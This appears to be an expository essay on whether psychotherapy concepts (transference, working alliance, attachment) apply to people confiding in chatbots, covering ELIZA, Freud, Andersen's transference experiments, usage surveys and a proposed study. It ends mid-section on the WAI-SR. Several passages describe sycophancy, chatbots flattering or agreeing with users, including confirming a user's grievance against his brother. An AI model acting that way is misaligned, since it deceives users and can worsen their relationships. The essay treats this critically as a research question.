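# Transference toward AI systems and what research on the therapeutic alliance predicts

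## What transference, alliance and attachment mean

In psychotherapy, transference occurs when a patient carries feelings and expectations from earlier important relationships over to the therapist. The working alliance, also called the therapeutic alliance, is the agreement between patient and therapist about what they are doing and why, together with their emotional bond. Psychotherapists have written about transference for more than a century and have measured the alliance for decades. Since large language models reached the public in late 2022, a great many people have begun to confide in chatbots, and some call the chatbot a friend. Psychologists and AI developers now want to know whether these concepts apply to chatbots, and whether what therapists have learned about bonds, quarrels and endings predicts what users will experience.

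### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

The first recorded case involved a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote between 1964 and 1966 to hold typed conversations. In *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), he described in detail how it worked and said he hoped readers would then stop being dazzled by it.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence for keywords and keeps the highest-ranked one. It then tries that keyword's templates until one fits. For "It seems that you hate me", the fitting template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". A second rule puts the words between "you" and "me" into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you", though nothing in the program represents what hating is. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a vague remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

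The keywords and rules sit in a separate script, and the famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected a client's statements back instead of interpreting them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because the program could then work without any knowledge of the world. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum probably never aimed to simulate therapy. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues, from the original paper's title and a manuscript he signed, that he meant ELIZA as a platform for research on communication between people and machines.

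According to IEEE Spectrum, Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues to try the program while he watched, and many told it about problems in their lives and relationships. They still felt close to it after he explained that it understood nothing. In his best-known example, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The example comes from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as quoted in a post to the Humanist Discussion Group mailing list.

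These are one man's recollections, without a count of how many users reacted this way or a measure of how strongly. They do show that a person can know what a program is and still want to use it in private.

The 1966 paper also includes a sample conversation in which a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, that she is unhappy, and that her mother takes care of her. She then tells the program that it is like her father in some ways. When it asks what resemblance she sees, she answers that it is not very aggressive but does not want her to notice, that it never argues with her, and that it is afraid of her. She adds that her father is afraid of everybody. Weizenbaum presented this as a typical exchange and did not identify the speaker, so it is an illustration and not a case history. But ELIZA had done little except swap pronouns, so she had supplied any resemblance to a timid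 father herself. Weizenbaum wrote more generally that the insight and background knowledge people attribute to such a partner are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

### Transference and what surrounds it

In "The Dynamics of Transference" (1912), Sigmund Freud argued that each person acquires, from disposition and early experience, a characteristic way of loving. He compared it to a stereotype plate, which a printer uses to make repeated copies. Someone whose need for love is partly unmet will approach each new person with the same expectations, including the analyst. Freud distinguished positive transference, which is affectionate, from negative transference, which is hostile. In his view, treatment benefits from friendly feelings that the patient can readily acknowledge, but hostile and erotic feelings hinder it. He also insisted that psychoanalysis does not create transference,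 since patients in other institutions show it too.

Freud's 1915 paper "Observations on Transference-Love" deals with the patient who falls in love with her analyst. Freud told analysts to attribute this love to the situation, not to their own charms. They should neither return it nor order the patient to suppress it, but let her feel it and trace its origins with her. He conceded that ordinary love also repeats childhood patterns, so transference-love differs from it in degree but is still genuine. Calling a feeling transference is a claim about its origin, and the feeling may still be entirely sincere.

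Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, give a modern example. A patient gets on badly with her father, and her therapist has a similar haircut or tone of voice. Without meaning to, she starts to treat the therapist as she treated her father. She complains about the therapist, finds him hard to trust and begins to miss sessions, although he has done nothing to earn this reaction.

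Countertransference is the therapist's emotional reaction to the patient, including reactions to the patient's transference. Freud saw it as a hazard that the analyst had to master. Later analysts, following a 1950 paper by Paula Heimann, came to use it as information, reasoning that a therapist who feels oddly bored or protective may be learning how other people feel around this patient. It is doubtful that chatbots have countertransference. But language models do have trained tendencies that a user's emotion can trigger, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). These tendencies can do some of the same damage as unexamined countertransference, whether or not the model has feelings.

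Starting in the 1960s, the analyst Ralph Greenson distinguished transference from two other parts of the relationship between patient and therapist, the working alliance and the "real relationship". The psychologist Charles Gelso later defined the real relationship as one in which each person is genuine with the other and sees the other more or less accurately. All three parts can appear within ten minutes. For example, a patient arrives late and expects a scolding because her mother used to scold her (transference). She takes out the panic diary that she and the therapist agreed she would keep (alliance). She notices that the therapist has a cold and hopes he feels better soon (real relationship).

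The real relationship is the hardest of these concepts to apply to a program. A user who knows they are talking to a language model sees it accurately, so that half of the definition can hold. Whether the program can be genuine in return depends on what, if anything, goes on inside it, and questionnaires given to users can't determine that.

### The working alliance

Most researchers now use the definition of the working alliance that the American psychologist Edward Bordin proposed in 1979. In it, an alliance consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond. Bordin extended the concept beyond psychoanalysis, arguing that an alliance exists wherever one person seeks change and another offers to help, including between students and teachers as well as patients and therapists.

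Suppose a man sees a physiotherapist after a knee operation. They agree on a goal, which is for him to walk to the shops without a stick by spring, and on a task, which is forty painful knee bends a day. He also trusts her enough to admit that he skipped a week, which is the bond. If he secretly wants to play football again and she is only trying to get him up the stairs, they can have a poor alliance even if they like each other a great deal.

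In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) treat "therapeutic", "helping" and "working" alliance as names for the same thing. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and a short one, the WAI-SR, has separate items for goal, task and bond. When the helper is a program, researchers speak of a digital therapeutic alliance, meaning the alliance that the user reports, since the user is the only party they can ask.

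Alliance and transference can vary independently. An alliance concerns shared work in the present, and a person can have an excellent one with a helper who does not remind them of anyone.

### Attachment, and what it is not

Attachment comes from a different line of research, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby began by studying children separated from their parents and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed by observing infants and mothers. An attachment is a bond with a particular figure, and researchers recognise it by four functions:

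- Proximity seeking: the person tries to stay close to the figure or in contact with it.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure when frightened, ill or upset, and calms down.
- Secure base: knowing that the figure is available, the person goes off and explores.
- Separation distress: the person is upset when contact ends or looks likely to.

A toddler in a playground shows all of them within 15 minutes, while adults show them mostly toward partners, close friends and parents. In 2026, reviewers were still asking whether any bond with a chatbot meets this standard.

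This standard is demanding, and much of what journalists call attachment to AI falls short of it. Most people who like their dentist don't think of the dentist when they are frightened at night, and people use email often without becoming attached to it. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things, is a belief or a manner of speaking, and it doesn't require attachment either. A driver who calls a car stubborn may still sell it without regret. Ties to media figures come closer to attachment. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called them "para-social" in 1956, when they described television viewers who felt that they knew the host. The television model fits chatbots only in part, because a chatbot answers its users and often remembers them, while a host doesn't know who the viewer is and never answers.

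Dependence and addiction can coexist with attachment and look like it from outside. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a form of dependence in which comfort from the program begins to displace other people or activities. Addiction adds loss of control, meaning that the person tries to cut down, fails, and continues despite the harm. Separation distress on its own does little to distinguish attachment from addiction, because a child separated from its mother and an addicted person cut off from a drug are both distressed. A more informative sign is whether the person uses the relationship as a secure base for engaging with the world, as in a good attachment, or withdraws from the world, as in addiction.

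### One message under each concept

Colin, an invented user, is a 52-year-old bus driver. When he was a boy and talked about school, his father would pick up the newspaper. One night, after a row with his brother, Colin types to a chatbot, "you're the only one who listens."

If this is transference, the newspaper plays some part in it. We would expect Colin to apologise for going on too long, or to take a short answer as a sign that the program has lost interest. We would also expect his wife and his supervisor to have seen the same touchiness.

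Perhaps, though, he has spent the week using the chatbot to work out what to say to his brother, and the message means that the work is going well. That would be an alliance. He could readily say what he and the chatbot are trying to do and how, and he might speak just as warmly of a good union representative.

Evidence of attachment would come from what Colin does over months, since the sentence itself can't show it. That evidence would be whether he goes to this program first when he is upset, whether he comes away calmer, whether being able to return to it makes him readier to ring his brother, and how he reacts when the service is down for a day.

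When Colin describes the chatbot as "the only one" that "listens", the word "listens" is anthropomorphic but may only be a figure of speech. "The only one" is more worrying. If he used to telephone his sister on nights like this and has stopped, he is showing emotional reliance. If he has sworn off the chatbot three times and is driving his bus on four hours' sleep, addiction is the better word. He may also just be complimenting the chatbot because it is half past one in the morning and nobody else is awake to reply.

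Several of these can be true together. They all look identical in a chat log, so a researcher needs more than a count of such messages before calling them transference or attachment. Other evidence is needed, such as the user's history, his behaviour between conversations, and what he does when the program is gone.

### Three kinds of product

The type of system Colin is using also matters. Therapy chatbots such as Woebot, Wysa and Tess are meant to treat or relieve psychological problems. According to Holohan and Fiske, they check in with the user, help to name emotions and suggest exercises; Woebot and Tess follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character. The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) names Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and describes such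 products as chatbots for personal conversation more than for completing tasks. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can draft a letter or debug a program, and can also discuss a divorce if the user brings it up.

Bordin's three components (goals, tasks and bond) play different roles in therapy chatbots, companion apps and assistants. A therapy chatbot has built-in goals and tasks, but a bond may or may not form. A companion app offers the bond as the product, usually without an agreed goal. With an assistant, the user sets tasks one after another, and any bond is a by-product. A finding about one kind of product therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

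In practice the categories overlap, mostly because people use general-purpose assistants as companions. Boles (2026) notes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, but many people use it for relationship advice, romantic chat or company.

### How many people this concerns

The most quoted figure is that 27 percent of US adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The Washington Post published it on 2 September 2026, from a survey Elon University ran in May. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adults online and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified, and Post staff helped write the questions. Use was far more common among adults aged 18 to 29 (36 percent) and 30 to 49 (38 percent) than among those 65 and over (14 percent).

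The figure is a share of adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including entertainment, so casual users qualify. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 31 percent of those who qualified consider their AI a friend, or about one in twelve internet-using adults. Half (51 percent) agree that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset, which sounds like a safe haven. But most are not attached by the separation test, since only 24 percent would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 36 percent would not miss it at all.

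Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. According to The Next Web (2026), 10 percent used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship. These figures are lower than the 27 percent because Pew asked specifically about those two uses, while the 27 percent also includes uses such as writing limericks.

Among American adults, at least, companion apps account for little of this use, and the typical person confiding in a machine uses a general-purpose assistant. Of the people who qualified for the Elon survey, 83 percent had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI.

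*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a November Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend also reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, AI use affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Ratings of these friendships varied by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was in the middle.

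In a separate survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). People still ranked first as confidants, with 68 percent of respondents finding it easy to talk to friends about such matters and 61 percent to their parents.

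## Transference in people and toward chatbots

To show that someone is treating a chatbot as a father or a former husband, a researcher needs to know something about the earlier relationship and find signs of it in the new one that the new partner did not cause. A survey of how many people confide in chatbots can't show this. Freud relied on his own clinical judgement, but later psychologists developed two methods that other people can check. Susan Andersen, a social psychologist at New York University, tests whether people misremember a stranger who resembles someone they love. Lester Luborsky, a psychotherapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, worked out how to score the stories patients tell about other people.

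### A stranger who likes to knit

Andersen's standard experiment takes two sessions. In the first, each participant names someone important to them, such as a sister, and describes her in sentences of two to six words, with as many unfavourable sentences as favourable ones. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) gives "plays the flute" as an example. The participant then ranks the sentences by how well they fit the sister. Weeks later, the participant returns for what seems to be an unrelated study and reads about a stranger. Some of the sentences about the stranger come from the description of the sister, and the rest are unrelated filler. *Transference and Its Usefulness in Psychotherapy in the Light of Empirical Evidence* (Suszek, Wegner and Maliszewski, 2015) describes a version in which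 the gap is two weeks and participants expect to talk to the stranger afterwards.

The participant then takes a memory test, reading a list of sentences and rating how sure they are that each one appeared in the description of the stranger. The key sentences are true of the sister but were not in the description. Suppose the sister knits and is very self-confident, but the description mentioned only the knitting. Participants tend to "remember" reading that the stranger is self-confident.

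Perhaps everyone thinks of knitters as self-confident. To rule that out, Andersen pairs each participant with another one who reads exactly the same description, although the sister in question means nothing to them. Psychologists call this a yoked control. The measure of transference is then a subtraction:

T = (mean confidence in the unseen sentences when the stranger resembles one's own significant other) − (mean confidence in the same sentences when the stranger resembles someone else's)

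Both people read the same words, so a positive T can't be due to the wording. Andersen and Baum (1994) made this comparison and found the false memories they had predicted. Participants also transferred more of their feelings about their significant other to a stranger who resembled that person. The memory result replicated earlier work that began with Andersen and Cole (1990). In those first experiments, each participant read about several strangers, only one of whom resembled the participant's significant other.

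A less obvious objection is that the participant may just be recalling the first session, since she wrote those sentences about her sister a few weeks earlier and people remember their own words better than other people's. Andersen's group therefore also asked participants to write other descriptions, such as one of an acquaintance who did not matter to them or one of a social type. The false memories were stronger for the significant other than for these other descriptions. That difference is the evidence of transference, because a raw count of false memories would include some caused by ordinary confusion.

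Expectations and feelings carry over as well as memories. In the experiments that Andersen and colleagues review, participants who read about a stranger resembling someone they loved expected the stranger to accept them and wanted to confide in him or her. In one experiment, they moved their chairs closer to where the stranger was going to sit. Participants preferred to keep their distance if the stranger resembled someone they disliked. Participants' facial expressions differed between the two cases while they were still reading. *Facial-Feature Resemblance Elicits the Transference Effect* (Kraus and Chen, 2010) showed that a face can be enough to trigger transference, using photographs that participants had earlier rated as looking like their significant other.

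People also change somewhat during transference. Andersen and Chen (2002), in *The relational self*, proposed that memory links each significant other to a version of the self, so a man who is gentle with his wife and pushy at work has both versions available. A stranger who activates the memory of a significant other also activates the version of the self linked to that person. Hinkley and Andersen (1996) found this by asking participants to describe themselves before and after reading about such a stranger.

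In the study most relevant to chatbots, Berk and Andersen (2000) had participants talk by telephone to a real stranger who did not know the study's purpose. They had led some participants to believe that the stranger resembled a significant other. Judges who did not know the condition then rated the stranger's side of the conversation. Participants drew out the behaviour they expected. Strangers sounded warmer when the participant associated them with a loved person than with a disliked one, and this difference disappeared when there was no resemblance.

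People also transfer old disappointments to strangers. Participants became more hostile when a stranger resembled a significant other whom they loved but who had never shown them enough affection. When that significant other was a relative, the more hostile participants also worked longer at a task that they believed would make people like them.

Transference seems to happen without effort. In *Activating transference without consciousness*, Glassman and Andersen (1999) had participants play a computer game with a supposed partner, and found the effect even though they flashed the cues too briefly for participants to notice. Other laboratories found it more often in people tested at the wrong time of day for their body clock and in people who dislike leaving a question open.

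Andersen and Miranda's *Transference* (2000) concludes that Freud was partly right. People do carry old relationships into new ones, but they do it everywhere, not just in analysis, and Andersen and Miranda knew of no evidence that the content comes from unconscious sexual conflict in childhood. They measure an ordinary habit of memory. A Freudian might reply that this leaves out much of the concept, since nobody in these experiments falls in love or stops attending sessions.

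In most of these experiments, participants only read a page of sentences about a stranger, and in Glassman and Andersen's, the supposed partner didn't exist. Transference in Andersen's sense therefore doesn't require a person at the other end, although it may require believing there is one, as her participants did.

### Scoring the stories patients tell

Luborsky's method, the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme (CCRT), starts from transcripts of therapy sessions. Judges mark every passage in which the patient describes an encounter with a particular person, called a relationship episode. In each episode they identify what the patient wanted from the other person (the wish), how that person responded or how the patient expected them to respond, and what the patient then felt or did. The combination that recurs most often across episodes is the patient's theme. According to Suszek and colleagues,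 most patients have several themes, but one usually dominates.

Colin, the bus driver whose father picked up the newspaper when he talked about school, might also describe in his first sessions a brother who looked at his phone and a supervisor who cut him off. In each story he wishes someone would hear him out, the other person loses interest, and he apologises and goes quiet. If he later tells his therapist, "Sorry, you must have heard all this before," a judge would look for the same three components in that remark.

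These judgements are of little use unless judges agree. In 1988, Paul Crits-Christoph, Luborsky and others tested agreement on 35 patients and obtained weighted kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for judgements about stories, but two trained readers would still often describe the same patient differently.

Fried, Crits-Christoph and Luborsky then compared patients' themes with how the same patients experienced their therapists. They reported in 1992 that the two were highly similar, and two later studies with somewhat modified procedures had similar results. Some patients showed no such similarity at the start of therapy, which the researchers took to mean that transference had not yet developed. They may be right, but almost any failure to find a match could be explained this way, so a stricter test would require specifying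 in advance when the match should appear.

Suszek and colleagues also cite studies in which patients and therapists noticed transference in therapies that were not psychodynamic. In some of these studies, a mother's coldness during the patient's childhood or the patient's usual way of relating to others predicted the kind of transference that developed. This is some evidence against the suspicion that psychoanalysts see transference because they look for it, or that their patients produce it because they have read about it.

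The psychologist John Shlien made a more basic objection, that a patient may find her therapist cold because the therapist is cold. In his analogy, a lemon tastes sour to a thirty-year-old because lemons are sour, not because the first one tasted sour at age three. The psychoanalyst Ida Macalpine had argued in 1950 that the setting produces transference, because analysis keeps adults in the position of a frustrated child. Merton Gill later insisted that some of what patients feel is a response to what the analyst really does. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (2014) reports that clinicians still disagree about what transference is, and describes a relational view in which patient and therapist create it together.

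Andersen's yoked control answers Shlien's objection because two people respond to the same stranger, and only one of them finds the stranger familiar. But these strangers matter little to the participants. The CCRT covers relationships that do matter to people, though researchers using it cannot give two patients an identical therapist.

### What transference predicts for chatbot users

A language model could be that identical therapist, or close to it. Thousands of people talk to the same model, and a researcher can keep its instructions and opening words constant.

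If people carry expectations from old relationships over to a chatbot, they would not all expect the same treatment from it. Colin would watch for signs that it was bored, while another user would wait for it to tell her off. If nearly everyone instead describes the chatbot as patient and uncritical, that description is probably accurate.

To show transference, the differences between users also have to match each user's history with people. A user who expects criticism from everyone because she is depressed this month would differ from Colin without transferring any particular relationship. If users are transferring past relationships, a user's CCRT, scored from stories about people by judges who haven't seen the user's chats, should predict what that user expects of the chatbot better than another user's CCRT does.

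The effect should then be stronger the more a chatbot resembles someone the user has known. The resemblance might come from a name, a synthetic voice, or a way of ending messages. An update that changed the chatbot's manner could remove the resemblance for one user and create it for another, so complaints about the "new personality" would partly depend on whom the old one reminded users of. Given the body-clock findings, the effect should also be stronger for a morning person late at night than for the same person in the morning.

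These cues vary between products. Therapy chatbots are presented as helpers and have a fairly uniform manner, so they might remind users of parents, teachers or previous therapists. Some companion apps let users choose a character's face and personality. Someone who models a character on a former girlfriend knows where the feelings come from, and the character is closer to a portrait of her than a product of transference. A general-purpose assistant begins with few personal cues, but it can adapt its tone to each user and may remember earlier conversations. After a month, it may behave quite differently with two different users. Gill's objection then applies again, because differences in what the users expect could come partly from how the assistant has responded to them.

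The telephone experiment suggests this problem is even worse. If people can get an unsuspecting stranger to act as they expect within one call, they can probably do the same with a model trained to go along with its users. Any chat log then mixes the user's expectations with the model's accommodation to them. Researchers should therefore measure what the user expects before the model's first reply.

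### Warmth is not yet transference

In 2021, Holohan and Fiske wrote that no one had studied transference in AI-based therapy, so they could draw only on remarks from people in trials of therapy chatbots. One participant loved Woebot, hoped they would be friends forever, and was happy that it had "remembered" to check in, though the check-ins were scripted. The participant didn't mention anyone from their past in this remark. Holohan and Fiske cautiously presented such remarks as signs of the kind of connection from which transference could develop.

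Joseph and Babu (2024), in *Transference and the psychological interplay in AI-enhanced mental healthcare*, are less cautious. They write that research shows patients frequently projecting emotional responses onto AI systems, citing as examples Woebot, Replika, and Ellie, a virtual interviewer for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. But they describe users who feel safe with these programs, think the programs understand them, and disclose more because nobody is judging them. They count seeing a chatbot as empathetic as a form of positive transference, a definition so broad that it would also cover liking a polite shop assistant. Their opinion article contains no measurements of its own, and it groups Replika, a companion app, with therapy chatbots, although people use it for different reasons.

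They make one testable suggestion, that people with personality disorders involving intense emotions and unstable relationships may take a chatbot's answers as personal slights. If the chatbot has been courteous throughout, hostility toward it would be better evidence of transference than affection, because the chatbot's behaviour explains hostility less well.

The woman in Weizenbaum's sample conversation comes closer than any of these users, since she compares ELIZA to her father and lists the resemblances. But this is only one conversation, and ELIZA had asked her what resemblance she saw. Studies that relate attachment anxiety to chatbot use measure a general disposition and do not show that a user is repeating a particular relationship. Researchers have also used the CCRT to build simulated clients, but these have no earlier relationships to transfer.

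For now, we can only infer that people transfer old relationships to chatbots, because they do so with strangers they know only from written descriptions, and they treat chatbots like people in many ways. The inference is reasonable and unlikely to be completely wrong, but knowing that the partner is a machine might weaken the effect considerably.

### Is it transference if nobody is there?

Holohan and Fiske think the question needs rephrasing. They draw on Karen Barad, a theorist of science who argues, following the physicist Niels Bohr, that a measuring apparatus helps produce the phenomenon it measures. They see therapy as such an apparatus, in which transference emerges from the combination of therapist, patient, consulting room, regular meetings, techniques and ways of speaking. Replacing the therapist with a phone app that is available day and night changes the apparatus, so what emerges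 may look like transference but differ from it in ways nobody can predict.

In their example, a patient is relieved that a chatbot can't judge her. Her mother judged her constantly, and she still grants her mother great authority. Because she has come to associate authority with judgement, she ends up looking down on the chatbot and stops taking its help seriously, although she feels safe with it.

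This is a good example because Andersen's theory would not obviously predict it. The chatbot sets off the reaction by being unlike the mother, whereas Andersen's strangers set it off by resemblance. A study could test for it by asking whether people with harshly critical parents rate a chatbot as both safer and less worth listening to. The position's weakness is that it is hard to tell what would count against it. If every new setting produces its own phenomenon, failing to find ordinary transference toward chatbots confirms the theory as readily as finding it does.

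In *Beyond the black box*, Govrin (2025) argues, partly on logical grounds, that AI can't replace a psychodynamic therapist. He draws on the psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco, who held that the unconscious treats every relation as symmetrical, so that if John is Peter's father, Peter is also John's father. Without one-way relations there is no before and after, so the unconscious is timeless, and opposite wishes can exist in it without cancelling each other. Govrin says algorithms can't reproduce unconscious thought because they run step by step, preserve one-way relations and follow the rule against contradiction.

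This argument is too quick, because how a program runs does not by itself show what it can represent. A word processor follows classical logic, yet it can store a sentence about a man who both loves and hates his son. Brains also work through physical events that happen in order. Govrin himself mentions critics who doubt that Matte-Blanco's account has an empirical basis. And even if chatbots have nothing like an unconscious, transference depends on the user's unconscious.

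His clinical argument is stronger. A patient he calls Rebecca came to him after her fourth failed relationship. She copied his appearance and way of speaking, and sent him gifts and many emails. He noticed himself growing foggy and withdrawn in sessions, and realised he was defending himself against being swallowed up. When he described her clinging and his own struggle to stay separate as a difficulty they shared, she slowly began to experience him as connected to her but a different person. He thinks a chatbot would have treated her compliments and copied phrases as signs that things were going well. It has no separate self to defend, so it would have had no discomfort to learn from.

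The chatbot half of this story is conjecture. A model might recognise from the text that a user was imitating it, whether or not it felt anything, and researchers could test this with transcripts. Still, Govrin identifies a real difference in the information available to a therapist and a model. He learned what Rebecca did to people partly from his own reactions to her, and a model without such reactions would have to work it out from her words.

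He accepts the philosopher Luca Possati's argument that both designers and users project their own feelings and fantasies into AI systems, but he disputes that a machine could receive these projections and do something useful with them. He, Joseph and Babu could therefore all be right about the user, even though they disagree about the treatment.

Govrin quotes Thomas Rabeyron, who sees talking to an analyst and talking to an AI as more alike. He argues that an analytic patient lies on a couch and only hears the analyst, so talking to an AI from the couch would not be very different. Govrin answers that the analyst's presence includes breathing, posture and the capacity to bear another person's distress. The patient also knows that someone is behind her who may remember on Thursday what she said on Monday because it mattered to them. Andersen's experiments leave open whether that knowledge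 is necessary for transference or only for treatment.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who has interviewed computer users since the 1970s, would readily agree that people project onto chatbots. In *The Second Self* (1984) she compared the computer to a Rorschach inkblot, in which people see what they bring to it. In *Alone Together* (2011) she added that ELIZA's users had helped sustain the illusion by typing things it could answer well. She objects on moral as well as psychological grounds that a program that acts as if it cares invites feelings that nobody receives, and that people may come to accept the performance as enough. In 2018 Turkle, Gillian Isaacs Russell and Todd Essig, a psychoanalyst who has helped lead the American Psychoanalytic Association's work on AI, warned therapists that treating a relationship on a screen as equivalent to one in the room would make it easier for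 the public to accept a simulated one.

Turkle's point about ELIZA also complicates the evidence. Someone who is playing along may tell a program that it is like her father because people say such things to therapists. To distinguish this from transference, a researcher needs a measure that people can't easily fake, and false memories are harder to fake than statements like this one.

### A blank partner and an agreeable one

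Psychoanalysts traditionally kept their own lives and opinions hidden so that the patient's expectations would stand out, as on a blank screen. A chatbot has no private life to hide, which suggests that it would attract even more projection than an analyst does.

Andersen's results support only part of this. Her participants needed gaps in what they knew about the stranger, but they filled those gaps from a significant other mainly when something in the description resembled that person. Andersen and Chen hold that memories of significant others are always readily accessible, so a completely blank partner might attract some projection, but a partner who is partly known and slightly familiar should attract more.

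ELIZA was more or less blank, but a modern assistant writes fluent paragraphs in a recognisable manner, usually attentive and eager to help. This manner will resemble a doting grandmother's more than an inattentive father's. If transference depends on resemblance, people with a doting grandmother should transfer more to the assistant.

Suppose Colin transfers his father to it anyway. In therapy, this would be useful because the old expectation could change. Suszek and colleagues cite research in which patients improved when their negative picture of the therapist became positive during therapy, but not merely because they had formed a negative picture. A negative picture was also associated with better results when the patient had strong insight into it. These findings are correlations, and they are separate from trials of interpreting transference to patients, but they fit the clinical idea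 that a patient has to work through the expectation and not just have it.

Govrin objects that an agreeable machine leaves a patient nothing to work through. Developers who want satisfied users will remove the disappointments that might teach a patient that a relationship can survive them. Sycophantic models make this worry concrete, but they do contradict some expectations. Whenever Colin apologises for going on too long, the chatbot will contradict his expectation by assuring him that he isn't boring it.

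Colin learns little from that assurance. Under Bayes' rule, an attentive reply multiplies the odds that someone is interested in him by the probability of that reply if the person is interested, divided by its probability if the person is bored. Suppose an interested friend sounds attentive 90 percent of the time and a bored one does half the time. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so each attentive conversation nearly doubles the odds, and ten independent ones multiply them by about 357. A chatbot that sounds attentive to everybody has a ratio of 1, so even ten attentive conversations leave the odds unchanged. The figures are invented and people do not update their feelings by arithmetic, but the example shows how someone can receive a thousand kind replies and still say, "It's programmed to be nice."

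Sycophancy can even confirm the old expectation. If Colin writes, "You're getting tired of me," an agreeable model may apologise for giving that impression, which he can take as proof. If he writes that his brother never listens, it may agree that the brother sounds dismissive. These replies hardly change his view of the chatbot, but they worsen his view of his brother.

None of this is unique to machines. A therapist who praised everything would be just as uninformative, and developers can train a model to disagree, or to ask Colin why he thinks it is tired. Govrin calls the limits of AI structural. That is true of lacking a body, but excessive agreement and letting a conversation run all night result from training choices.

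### An experiment that would test it directly

The obvious test is to repeat Andersen's experiment and vary whether participants believe their new partner is a person or an AI. In the first session, participants would describe a significant other and an acquaintance who doesn't matter to them. They would also tell an interviewer ten stories about encounters with people, from which judges would score a CCRT. Weeks later, in what looks like a separate study, they would read a short introduction written by a new conversation partner. Half would read an introduction containing traits of their own significant other, and half would read one containing traits of someone else's. Within each group, half would believe the partner is human and half would believe it is a language model, though the text would be the same.

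The test sentences have to describe things that either a person or a chatbot could do, such as making dry jokes, losing patience with vague questions or changing the subject when things get sad. No one will falsely remember that a language model plays the flute, so a test with items like that would miss even strong transference.

Participants would take the memory test and rate how much acceptance they expect before any live conversation, so that the model cannot adapt to them. This gives a value of T for each label. If T is positive for the AI label, people transfer significant others to something they know is a machine. If it is positive for the human label and zero for the AI label, transference depends on believing that the partner is a person. If both are positive, the difference between them shows how much that belief adds. The description of the unimportant acquaintance would control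 for the use of self-written material, as in Andersen's work.

Such a study needs a larger sample than one might expect. If resemblance raises false-memory confidence by 0.4 standard deviations when people believe the partner is human, about 100 people in each of two groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. To detect that the effect is half as large under the AI label, researchers would need about 4 × 7.84 / 0.2² = 784 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 altogether. A small study that found no difference between human and AI partners would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists. Having each participant read about several partners, as Andersen and Cole did, would considerably reduce the number of people needed.

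After the memory test, participants could talk to the model for twenty minutes. As in the telephone experiment, judges who don't know the labels would rate both sides of the conversation to see whether users draw the expected behaviour out of the model. Other judges would score what each user seemed to want from the model, how they expected it to respond and how they reacted. They would then check whether these scores fit that user's CCRT better than other participants' CCRTs. This comparison is needed because wishing for understanding and fearing rejection are common themes, so a match with the user's own CCRT alone would be weak evidence.

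Testing the argument about agreeable partners would require a longer study. Researchers could assign people to a sycophantic model or to a friendly one that disagrees when it has reason to, and ask them every week for two months how they expect the chatbot and the people in their lives to respond to them. If Govrin is right, users of the sycophantic model would come to expect kindness from the chatbot but still not from other people.

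## What the working alliance predicts in human therapy

Research on the alliance is far ahead of research on transference, partly because a patient can rate an alliance in a few minutes. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 alliance measures in the studies they pooled, but about 70 percent of the newest studies used some version of the Working Alliance Inventory.

### Twelve statements about a helper

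The original inventory has 36 items, 12 each on goals, tasks and the bond, and takes five to ten minutes to complete, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital. Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy later shortened it to the 12-item WAI-SR, with four items per scale. Clients rate how often each statement is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). "My therapist and I respect each other" is a bond item, and "We agree on what is important for me to work on" is a goal item. The task items cover whether the work seems right to the client. One is about whether it has given the client new ways of looking at the problem, and a client who is already improving has an obvious reason to agree with it.

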